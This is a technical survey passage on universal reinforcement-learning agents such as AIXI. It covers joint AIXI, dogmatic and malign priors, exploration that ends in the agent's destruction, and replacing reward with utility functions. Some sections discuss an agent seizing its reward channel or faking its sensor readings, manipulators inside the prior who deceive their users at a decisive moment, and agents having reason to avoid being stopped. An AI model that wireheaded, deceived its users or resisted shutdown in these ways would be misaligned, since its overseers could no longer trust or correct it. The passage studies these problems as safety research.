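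In the second game, each player receives 2 if both cooperate. Rob can instead exploit Omega, getting 3 and leaving Omega with nothing, but finding out how takes a long computation that heats his machine. Omega defects whenever it detects the heat, and then both get 1. Rob should therefore skip the computation and cooperate, which gets him 2. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs at every step and can't choose to stop, so it gets 1.

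A reader suggested that Rob could make his temperature useless as a signal by always being hot. If he cooperates with probability $q$, Omega expects $2q$ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate when $q$ is above one half. Rob then earns $3-q$ on average, which approaches 2.5 as $q$ falls toward one half. Soares replied that in his game Omega has already committed to punishing Rob for being hot.

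The obvious fix for the first game is to let AIXItl write to all its registers. Soares answers that the machine may then stop being AIXItl after one step, so the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. Another reader found a way round this, in which AIXItl outputs a complete program that the machine runs for a while before restoring AIXItl from a backup. Omega inspects only eight registers and lets the last of them start any other code once the wait is over, so its rules seem to allow this. If so, the failure comes from how Soares connected AIXItl to its machine. But AIXItl still doesn't know that it depends on the backup, which is an object in the world.

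Wyeth doubts that such games matter much in practice. He compares them to a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern, which most people's scans would not. He suggests that a practical agent could choose some of its own computations as actions and observe the results, much as people direct their attention. That extension is sensible, but the comparison with brains probably understates the problem, because a program's owner can read its code far more easily than a doctor can read a mind.

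### One sequence of actions and percepts

Wyeth's repair still treats actions as inputs that no hypothesis explains. Joint AIXI, the agent that Wyeth and Hutter analyse, drops that restriction. Its hypotheses $\nu_i$ are probability rules for the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, with prior weights $w_i$. After history $h$ and action $a_t$, it gives the next percept the probability

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)},$$

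and it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under these forecasts. The weights of the hypotheses therefore depend on the agent's actions, including the one it is still considering. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world.

Suppose that each percept copies the action, and that the agent's presses happen to follow the binary digits of π. Hypothesis A predicts the presses perfectly but treats the percepts as coin tosses. Hypothesis B treats the presses as coin tosses but predicts that the percepts copy them. Both give a history of $n$ rounds a probability of $2^{-n}$, so if they start with equal weight, they have equal weight after every round. When the agent makes its next press, to which A gave probability 1 and B gave 1/2, A comes to have twice the weight of B. The agent then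 gives a probability of 2/3 that the percept will copy the press, and this figure is the same in every round. AIXI ignores how well its hypotheses predict presses, so after ten rounds it would be more than 99.9 per cent sure.

If the agent instead pressed the digit that A ruled out, that press would eliminate A and raise the forecast to 1 before any new percept arrived, whereas AIXI would infer nothing from its own press.

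A third hypothesis resolves the deadlock by combining the digits of π with copying. Even if it is ten bits longer than the others, its weight equals theirs after ten rounds and exceeds theirs from then on. Such a hypothesis exists whenever the actions follow a computable rule, so the sequence in Wyeth and Hutter's negative theorem has to be uncomputable.

Even on that sequence, joint AIXI's forecasts converge to the truth once they are rescaled, so the probability it gives the wrong percept must become negligible. Semimeasure loss keeps its forecast of the right percept below 1. Martin and colleagues interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its probability of death, so on their reading joint AIXI keeps assigning some probability to dying.

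It remains open whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. If its behaviour ever settled into a computable pattern in a computable deterministic environment, the usual guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor would apply again, but its policy is not known to be computable. Wyeth and Hutter also leave open whether rescaling helps in random environments, though they think it probably doesn't.

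Both theorems rest on a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected digits of a sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) report in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that the paper's positive result depends on a proof cited only as a private communication, and that they found no public version of that proof. They give their own bounds. If a program of $k$ bits can check a rule, the squared errors on the digits the rule fixes sum to at most a constant times $k^4\,2^{2k}$. Because this sum is finite, the errors must shrink to zero, which confirms the earlier result.

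For a 100-bit rule, the bound is about $10^{68}$ times an unknown constant, whereas the errors on a computable sequence with a 100-bit description total at most about 69 plus a constant. The bound is far smaller, polynomial in $k$, if each digit is a label that a program computes from the latest input within a fixed time limit, as in the copying environment. Even there, the sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that this sum stays bounded if the predictor is given the inputs without having to predict them, as AIXI is given its actions.

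They also think the negative result, which uses a particular definition of the universal mixture, holds for some universal mixtures but not all. Whether joint AIXI can fail to learn that its percepts copy its actions may therefore depend on the choice of prior.

Wyeth and Hutter consider two ways to mitigate this problem. The first gives every hypothesis separate, independent parts for the agent and the environment. The percept forecasts are then equivalent to AIXI's, up to a constant factor in the weights. The guarantees hold again, but the agent is back to assuming that it and the world have separate sources. The second turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before mixing, then judges it only by how well it predicts percepts. The resulting mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's, so it can't fail on the copying environment as joint AIXI does.

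### An agent that is only bits on a tape

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already gone much further in 2012 with space-time embedded intelligence. As Wyeth and Hutter summarise it, the proposal allows several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe, and a designer can choose only which bits to write there at the start.

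This removes the anvil problem, because smashing the agent is just another change to the tape. Reading its code and upgrading it are operations of the same kind. But Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

In Soares's Botworld game, the best program to write into the robot Rob's registers is a few lines of fixed code that win the game, and Soares says that this code is hardly a rational agent. Wyeth argues that once the details of one universe determine the best design, the designer is building a tool for a particular task, and it may no longer make sense to call the result an agent.

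Soares still prefers models of this kind for studying self-modification, because they can at least represent it. He and Fallenstein derived the procrastination paradox in a variant of this model, but only after assuming that the agent acts on formal proofs about its successors.

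## How much depends on the prior it starts with?

Bauwens and Kuznetsov think joint AIXI fails with some universal mixtures but not others. AIXI's own behaviour also depends on the mixture. In the two-button example, swapping the lengths of two short programs made the agent press the left button at every step, so it never learned what reward the right button would have given.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter examine how badly AIXI can behave when its prior is poorly chosen. Every prior they build is universal, meaning that it gives some weight to each computable environment, but they find that this requirement rules out very little bad behaviour.

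### Indifference and dogma

The indifference prior applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions, 0 and 1. It comes from a universal machine that reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask. If the mask bit for a step is 1, the machine flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to the rest of the program. All masks have equal weight, so whichever action the agent takes, half the weight belongs to programs that receive 0 and half to programs that receive 1. The agent's actions therefore don't change its forecasts, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties.

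This machine is contrived. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and extending the agent's lifetime requires building a new machine.

The dogmatic prior needs much less contrivance. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always press left", and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new prior is

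$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

It contains everything in $\xi$ at a reduced weight, so it is a universal mixture like any other.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent starts out about 99 per cent sure that pressing right leads to hell. In this example, left actually gives a reward of 0.1 a step and right would give 1. $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the reward from each press of left equally well, so Bayes's rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. After a million presses the agent has learnt that left gives 0.1, but it is still 99 per cent sure about hell. It values pressing right at no more than 0.0099, even if it expects a reward of 1 at every step wherever hell does not exist. It therefore keeps pressing left, although a single press of right would refute its belief.

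Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with this prior follows $\pi$ after every history in which $\pi$ still has an expected value above $\varepsilon$. Below that level, the agent loses little by deviating and may stop following $\pi$. They also apply the result to a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A policy that predicts only every third bit correctly gets a third of the maximum reward, and a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following it, although guessing at random would get half.

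The specialist who hoped to train AIXI on a false but consistent view of the world was in effect hoping for a mildly dogmatic prior. A designer could choose a policy known to be safe as $\pi$, but an AIXI that always follows $\pi$ is no more useful than $\pi$ itself, which the designer could have run directly.

One proposal for excluding such machines is to admit a machine only if it and some reference machine can imitate each other using short interpreters. The dogmatic machine in this example would probably still be admitted. Leike and Hutter estimate that running ordinary programs on it takes only about seven extra bits. Imitating it on the reference machine takes little more than a description of the reference machine and the policy, which here is just "always press left". They add that the rule merely moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried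 to find natural machines without such a reference by ranking machines according to how easily others simulate them, but the ranking he was looking for does not exist.

### Optimality without content

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which had seemed to favour AIXI whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior, therefore gives no reason to prefer it over other policies. For any policy and any rival that acts differently, Leike and Hutter's proof constructs a "buddy" environment in which the first policy earns more reward.

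No policy does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in some. A policy that does better anywhere must at some point choose a different action from $\pi$ after the same history. Consider an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 for ever otherwise. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because it has to store only one finite history and one action.

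Legg-Hutter intelligence ranks policies, but the ranking depends on the choice of universal machine. AIXI gets the highest score only if the examiner uses the same machine as AIXI. The examiner can instead choose a machine that puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the examiner picks the right machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

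These proofs show that bad machines exist, but leave open whether a machine somebody would naturally choose is bad. They do rule out any claim that AIXI behaves intelligently simply because its prior is universal.

### Why prediction recovers and action may not

Solomonoff's predictor also depends on the choice of machine, but a bad choice adds only a limited number of mistakes. By the dominance argument in the first section, someone betting on a deterministic sequence generated by a 100-bit program makes at most 100 mistakes. The dogmatic prior above leaves every environment with at least 0.005 of its former weight, so the same argument allows at most 107 mistakes, even over an infinite lifetime. The bettor sees each symbol whatever they predicted, so false beliefs about the sequence eventually lose their weight.

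An agent sees only the consequences of what it does. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI's forecasts for pressing left become accurate, as the convergence theorem guarantees, but its forecast for pressing right is never tested because it never presses right.

Leike and Hutter mention an exception. The best Bayesian policy eventually does as well as possible if the agent's horizon grows without limit and it considers only ergodic Markov decision processes, which are environments with no traps, where it can always get back to any state. The agent can recover from any mistake in such an environment, and the growing horizon gives it enough time to do so.

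Wyeth doesn't consider this a defect in AIXI. He argues that choosing a machine builds some knowledge into the agent, and that an agent which expects exploration to do more harm than good is right not to explore. AIXI still learns from whatever happens to it, so people can correct its mistaken beliefs by giving it suitable experience rather than leaving it to experiment.

That works well against the prior above. If engineers move the agent's arm so that it presses right once, and the history records the press as the agent's own, a reward of 1 eliminates $\nu$ at once. The agent then believes what it would have believed under $\xi$. But a slightly different prior could assign high probability to hell after the second press of right, or the hundredth, and one demonstration would not rule out those hypotheses. The engineers also have to know which belief is false and have a safe way to show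 that it is. "Knowledge" is also a misleading word for the contents of the prior, since $\nu$ held its 99 per cent before the agent had observed anything.

A reasonable-looking prior can also stop AIXI exploring, as a small example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows. One button always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown step, then pays 1 for ever. The agent gives a probability of one half to that step never coming and one quarter to its having come already, with the rest spread over later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button at the outset is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for staying with the first, so the agent tries it. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the button will never pay. Another try is then worth at most about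 0.455, so the agent never tries the button again, even if it starts paying at step 150.

### The cost of trying everything

The alternative is to make an agent explore more than its own estimates justify. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value in every computable environment. The weak version of this property requires it only on average over time. Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

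Several other agents are asymptotically optimal. One draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Another, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold. Both are optimal in the weak sense. Leike and Hutter listed the strong sense as impossible, citing an earlier theorem, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that achieves it if its horizon is bounded. The more Inq expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore. It is still unknown whether an agent whose horizon keeps growing could also be strongly optimal.

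These guarantees hold in every computable environment, so they don't depend on the choice of prior. But Cohen and colleagues prove that in a dangerous world, an agent with these guarantees is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability one.

Their proof assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent can never bring its value arbitrarily close to the maximum. It also assumes that some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which the agent can follow a computable course of action that, within a fixed number of steps, destroys it with at least some fixed probability. For agents that are optimal only in the weak sense, this situation must recur with a positive long-run frequency.

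The argument reverses the dogmatic prior. If an agent tries some risky course of action nine times and never again, there is a second computable environment identical to the true one except that a tenth attempt would bring a reward of 1 for ever. The agent can't tell the two apart without a tenth attempt. In the second environment, it falls short of the best possible value by a fixed amount whenever the opportunity returns, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent, and with endless attempts that chance falls to zero.

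Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if destruction stops being accessible before it happens. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital taking away a patient's pens. The word fits an agent that has broken its own arms, but the definition also covers one that has made its surroundings completely safe. The theorem applies to any event that the history of actions and percepts can register, not only the agent's own destruction, so an agent that remains able to destroy something its owners value will eventually do so.

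Asymptotic optimality is a weak requirement, because an agent stuck in a trap can meet it, just as such an agent can count as safely interruptible. The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and an agent that explored rarely enough might last a very long time. But some exploration is hard to justify however rarely it happens. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

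Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a human mentor. An agent on its own in a dangerous world must either risk never correcting its mistaken beliefs or run experiments that will destroy it. Most research on reinforcement learning avoids this choice by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake.

### Reasoners inside the prior

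Leike and Hutter had to design machines specifically to produce bad priors. But in 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior might be dangerous even on an ordinary machine, because some of its short programs contain intelligent beings who would try to steer its predictions. Writers on the subject call such a prior malign.

His argument starts with a civilisation that uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and bases important decisions on the predictions. A program that predicts the camera's data by modelling the real world has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out one camera on one planet, which takes many bits. Some short programs describe universes with simple laws and run them for an extremely long time. Intelligent life may evolve there without the program having to describe it. Some of its members may work out that their universe is the output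 of a short program, and so carries weight in the universal prior. They could then simulate civilisations that use the prior, find out what data those civilisations feed into it, and make their own universe output the same data. Their program would gain weight as long as it predicted correctly, until it output something false at a decisive moment.

Suppose the honest program is 100 bits long, the manipulated one is 90, and both have predicted everything correctly so far. The manipulated program then has 1,024 times the weight, so the mixture gives its false forecast a probability of 99.9 per cent. The next percept rules out the manipulated program, but by then the civilisation may have done something it can't undo. The limit on the number of mistakes doesn't protect against this because, as a commenter on Wyeth's later essay pointed out, a deceptive program can stay well within the limit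 and still time its errors.

Christiano thought that programs of this kind might start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting. Even if the manipulators have just a 1 per cent chance of making the attempt, their program loses only about seven bits' worth of weight.

One objection is that these beings can't know which part of their universe the program outputs. In the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critic of Christiano imagines a machine with 80 output rules, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The output has no effect on the inhabitants' world, so nothing they observe could favour one of the $3^{80}$ possibilities over another, and they can only guess, however clever they are.

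Christiano agreed that they would have to guess, but replied that they could prepare for many possible output rules at once. They could write their message in star-sized clumps of matter, in particle collisions of record energy, and on a quadrillion cameras. A rule that happens to read an ordinary camera on Earth is also one among a vast number, and nobody designed that camera to be easy to find. He admitted that the camera has the advantages of existing earlier in history and in a world with less going on, but he thought these advantages were small.

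Wyeth at first rejected the argument. He gives the name Predictoria to the universe whose inhabitants use the prior, and Adversaria to the one whose inhabitants try to manipulate it. Adversaria matters to Predictoria's forecasts only if it might be producing Predictoria's data, so accepting the argument means accepting that Predictoria may be a simulation. To him, this seemed to add a complication to physics that already explains the data. The simulators' plans would be hard to predict, and every step without interference makes interference less likely.

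Wei Dai answered in the comments by counting simulations. A program for the real Predictoria consists of laws of physics, starting conditions and a pointer to the right planet. A program for a simulated Predictoria has the same parts, but with Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. If the two programs are about equally long and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the simulations together far outweigh the original. The simulators could also abandon each simulation soon after interfering with it and start a new one from an untouched copy, in which case Predictoria's uneventful history would not be evidence against its being simulated.

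Wyeth partly concedes the point in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior doesn't assume that a computer inside the universe is making the predictions, so the data could come from anywhere, even the middle of a star. The honest program therefore needs bits to specify a decision-maker's location. Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only decision-makers, so a program that simulates Adversaria can leave out many of those bits. The argument then depends on whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to describe than the location does, and Wyeth isn't sure.

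He still denies that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one. Picking out one of a trillion simulations takes about 40 bits, so each gets about a trillionth of the weight a single simulation would have had. This holds if the program can refer to "the simulation" in a few bits when there is only one. If it has to specify a location by brute force, it is more likely to land on one of a trillion simulations than on a single one, and Wei Dai's count of simulations matters.

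Wyeth also thinks the threat fades, though slowly. A program that interferes at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and only a limited number of moments can have short descriptions (fewer than 1,024 can have one shorter than ten bits). So the moments at which Predictoria should expect interference become rarer, but its fear of interference might influence decisions for many years.

His other doubts are about Adversaria. Life has to evolve there fairly early, because a very late date takes more bits to specify. The inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators elsewhere. They also can't compute the universal prior they are trying to influence. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a related objection that understanding the prior well enough to control it may take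 as much computing power as using it. A commenter replied that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, so the manipulators might find a more efficient one. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

Nobody has proved that the prior is malign or that it isn't, and no proof could cover every universal machine, because the mixing trick behind the dogmatic prior can produce either kind. If the world is deterministic and 99.9 per cent of the prior's weight is on the true environment, manipulators never have more than about a thousandth of the influence. If that weight is instead on an environment that copies the true one until a chosen moment and then deceives, the prior is malign. Anyone attempting a proof would have to fix one machine and compare the lengths of the shortest programs for two universes, which no general method can compute. They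 would also have to establish what the inhabitants of one of those universes want.

### A prior that includes what the designer knows

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, propose a way to choose the prior that doesn't rely on an absolute notion of simplicity. They start from the fact that data alone never favour one prediction over another, so some preference has to come before the data. Suppose an unknown function turns whole numbers from 0 to 18 into whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we see that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. The same number of functions, about 15 quintillion, fit these observations for each of the 19 possible values at 0. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because guessing the next problem from past ones is a problem of the same kind.

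One proposal is for the learner to prefer whatever is accessible from its information vantage point, meaning a universal machine $U$ with access to a store $q$ of everything the learner already has. *Hamlet* takes many pages to write out, but it is simple from the vantage point of a computer connected to the internet, which can fetch it with one short command.

Write $M^q$ for Solomonoff's predictor with access to $q$, and compare it with a predictor $\mu_p$ that runs some other code $p$. The loss $L$ is the total of $-\log$ of the probabilities that a predictor gave to the data $x$ as they arrived. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that

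$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)+c_U,$$

where $MI^q(p:x)$ is the information that $p$ contains about the data beyond what $q$ already supplies, and $c_U$ is a constant that depends only on the machine. Another predictor can therefore do much better only if its code contains part of the answer. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that nobody need worry about having picked the wrong machine, since any better one that the learner has access to is already in $q$.

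This might weaken the case for a malign prior. If $q$ contains maps of the Earth and the camera's past recordings, the honest program no longer needs many bits to locate the camera, which is the step where Wyeth thought Adversaria had the advantage. How much this weakens the case depends on what Adversaria's program could do with the same data.

The theorem is about prediction, though, and holds only up to a constant. Switching from $\xi$ to the dogmatic prior adds less than eight bits to a predictor's total loss, however long the data sequence. That hardly matters for prediction, but the same switch is enough to keep AIXI pressing left forever.

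## Can a utility function take the place of reward?

Whatever its prior, AIXI maximises a reward that it receives through a channel, and a capable agent may get more reward by seizing that channel than by doing its task. Several researchers have therefore proposed removing the channel and building the goal into the agent as a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. The agent would then use its percepts only as evidence. The designer would have to decide what the rule should score.

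### Histories, programs and the true state

Suppose the owner of a greenhouse wants an agent to keep it at 20 degrees. The simplest rule scores histories, and it is well defined because the agent has access to the whole history. But if the score is 1 whenever the thermometer reads 20, the agent may hold a match under the thermometer, much as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent fakes its observations. The owner could deduct points for using matches, since the history also records actions. A contributor to a 2012 forum discussion objected that the agent would exploit any gap in such a list of prohibitions, so the list would have to be perfect.

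The same contributor proposed scoring the programs in AIXI's mixture instead. A program together with a sequence of actions determines everything that happens in the world it describes, including what the agent never sees. In AIXI's formula, the total reward can move inside the sum over programs, where a utility $u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)$ can replace it:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\;U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

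The agent now gains nothing by using the match. If 70 per cent of the surviving weight belongs to programs with a warm greenhouse, the score is 0.7. If the agent uses the match, most of the programs that still fit contain a cold greenhouse and a hot thermometer, so the score is low even though the reading is perfect.

Another contributor replied that this is still a utility over histories. One can score each history by averaging $u$ over the programs that fit it, weighting each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and an agent that uses this score behaves identically. The proposal is therefore a way to choose a good utility over histories, and it works only if $u$ distinguishes a program with a warm greenhouse from one with a false thermometer reading. The proposer thought that AIXI would handle this easily because it considers both programs, but it would still need a rule for telling them apart.

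The owner wants a utility function over the world's true state, but the formalism does not define one. In the theory of universal agents, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, and it does not represent objects such as a greenhouse. Programs that compute such a rule do have internal states, but two programs with different internal states can compute exactly the same rule, and then no experiment could show which of them is "really" running.

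### Hibbard's model-based agents

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) starts from how people judge whether their wishes are met. Hibbard believes that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he cannot see or hear them, and this belief satisfies his wish for them to be happy. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

His agent works in two steps. It first infers a model, the single most probable program given its history:

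$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability. These are finite programs that can make random choices, rather than the deterministic ones in AIXI's mixture. The agent then considers every sequence $z$ of internal states that the model $q_0=\lambda(h)$ might have gone through, and averages their utilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

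As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, such a utility has to depend on the entire history, because the model does.

In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and is then set at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. It can watch the switch, but it can also turn on a delusion box, which replaces what it sees with whatever it chooses. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so it averages $0.75+0.25\times0.5=0.875$. With the box permanently on, the agent would average 0.5, so it does not keep the box on.

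The other example has three variables, which run through a cycle that has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step. The agent sees two of them and scores by matching the third. If it turned on the box, it could still extrapolate the cycle, but it would miss the breaks and its guesses would get worse. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the right model during a training period. In support, he ran a program that tried 1,458 simple sets of rules and found that only the true set fitted the observations.

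These results are narrower than they look. In the first example, the agent needs to look only when the switch has just been reset, so it loses nothing by turning on the box for the other three steps. Hibbard compares constant watching with constant delusion but does not consider alternating between them. Alternating would do no harm in this example, because the agent knows it turned on the box and does not believe what the box shows.

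Hibbard explains that a model-based agent keeps observing because it gains from more accurate estimates. This is true of guessing games, but not always of his example in which utility is 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy. If Smith is healthy with probability 0.8, the agent's expected utility is 0.8 whether or not it checks on him. Checking helps only if the agent can act on the answer, such as by calling a doctor. The delusion box is unattractive in every case because the history includes the agent's own actions, so the model can discount observations that the agent faked. Ring and Orseau's deluded agents had utilities that depended on observations alone, so Hibbard's examples do not contradict their results.

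The proposal also comes with conditions:

- The environment has to be random. In a deterministic one, an agent that has learnt the model can predict everything without looking, so it no longer values its sight. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, repeats this restriction.
- The designer has to know something about the environment in advance. The utility function begins as a description, such as "the variable that the agent does not observe", and the agent has to find something in its learnt model that fits. If nothing fits, or several things do, the agent fails or goes on searching.
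- The delusion box has to be the right test. An agent without a reward signal cannot wirehead in the original sense. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, claims only that his agents avoid wireheading if one accepts the box as its natural extension.

The second condition matters most for a universal agent. Hibbard says a model-based utility is impossible when the designer knows nothing about the environment, and AIXI's definition assumes no knowledge of the environment. He expects the approach to work for machines built to act in the physical world, but acknowledges that two examples are not a proof about a class of agents.

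In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the agent infers its model from the history so far and uses that model to judge every future it considers. If it instead judged each future by the model it would hold by then, it could gain by misleading itself, much as the hedonistic chess program gained by replacing its goal.

### Utilities without an upper limit

Suppose the greenhouse owner now wants as many tomatoes as possible and sets the agent's utility equal to the number of tomatoes its sensors ever report. A theorem in Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) rules out this utility function for an agent with a prior like AIXI's.

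A simplified example shows how the expected total can be infinite. If for every $n$ there is an $n$-bit program that reports $2^n$ tomatoes, each program has weight $2^{-n}$ and adds exactly 1 to the expected total, so infinitely many of them add up to infinity. With real programs, the reported numbers can grow much faster than the weights shrink, because describing $10^{10^{10}}$ takes only a few more bits than describing $10^{10}$.

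The proof assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower bound computable from the environment's code, and that a program can find percepts that guarantee a utility above any given number. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs in some list prints before halting. No computable function stays above $B$ forever, because it would give a computable limit on what programs can print. De Blanc turns each program that prints a number $N$ into an environment that repeats the agent's percepts so far and then, whatever the agent does, gives it percepts worth at least $N$.

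The weights of these environments shrink, but no faster than $1/f(n)$ for some computable function $f$. The environment built from the program that prints $B(n)$ therefore contributes at least $B(n)/f(n)$ to the expected utility. This is at least 1 for infinitely many $n$, so the sum does not converge. The expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, and if the utility is also unbounded below, it is always undefined. Expected utility therefore can't rank watering the tomatoes above burning down the greenhouse. More experience doesn't help, because these environments are consistent with everything the agent has seen.

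AIXI avoids this problem because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its discounted total is finite. De Blanc considers smaller hypothesis classes and uncomputable utility functions as solutions, but thinks bounding the utility is simplest. With a limit of 1,000, all the toy programs longer than 20 bits together contribute less than 0.001. But a bound changes the goal. If $n$ tomatoes are worth $n/(n+1000)$, the first thousand are worth as much as all the tomatoes that could follow.

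De Blanc assumes that utility depends only on percepts, which he calls perhaps his most philosophically questionable assumption. He compares it to caring about your perception of your family instead of the family itself. Without this assumption the theorem no longer applies to the agent, but the sum may still fail to converge. The forum proposal to score programs simply assumed a bounded utility.

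Even a bounded utility may leave the agent without a best policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$. Pressing it one step later is always worth more, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter give a similar example and rule it out by requiring the utility to be continuous, so that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines its score. They prove that an optimal policy then exists. The forum proposal imposed a similar condition, and suggested that an agent without it could pick a policy that scores within some tiny margin of the upper limit and never reconsider.

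### What is a history worth if it stops?

With rewards, the obvious value of a history that ends early is the reward the agent had collected by then. A general utility function has no such default, yet AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop printing, and no algorithm can remove them all in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the probability these programs leave unassigned as the probability of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that unassigned probability tends to coincide with death. They consider another interpretation, in which some hypotheses merely stop giving predictions, so percepts may continue but the agent has no probabilities for them.

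On this reading a semimeasure $\nu$ stands for a whole set of probability distributions, all those that give each event at least the probability that $\nu$ gives it. Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral, which for utilities of 0 or more is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db.$$

It adds up the probabilities that the utility reaches each level $b$. The result equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so the agent in effect assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't know.

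An action might have two possible outcomes, a good one with utility 1 and probability 0.5, and a poor one with utility 0.2 and probability 0.3. The remaining 0.2 of probability is missing. The utility is certain to be at least 0.2, which contributes 0.2. It reaches the levels between 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.5, which contributes another 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for a total of 0.6.

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Calculation | Expected utility |
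|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | $0.5\times1+0.3\times0.2$ | 0.56 |
| Ignorance, worst case | $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.2$ | 0.60 |
| Rescaling to sum to one | $0.625\times1+0.375\times0.2$ | 0.70 |

An agent that could have 0.58 for certain would refuse this action on the first treatment and accept it on the other two.

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which the gap is wider. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time, and otherwise the percepts stop. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. If stopping means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, the lowest reward in this environment. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

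When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings of the missing probability give the same value for discounted reward, so ordinary AIXI behaves as though it were pessimistic about its ignorance. The values can differ if the designer shifts the rewards. In the earlier example of the two jobs, subtracting 1 from every reward made the agent seek death. Under the Choquet integral, the agent takes the safe job however the rewards are shifted, because the missing probability always counts as the lowest possible reward. An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance therefore still has reason to avoid being stopped.

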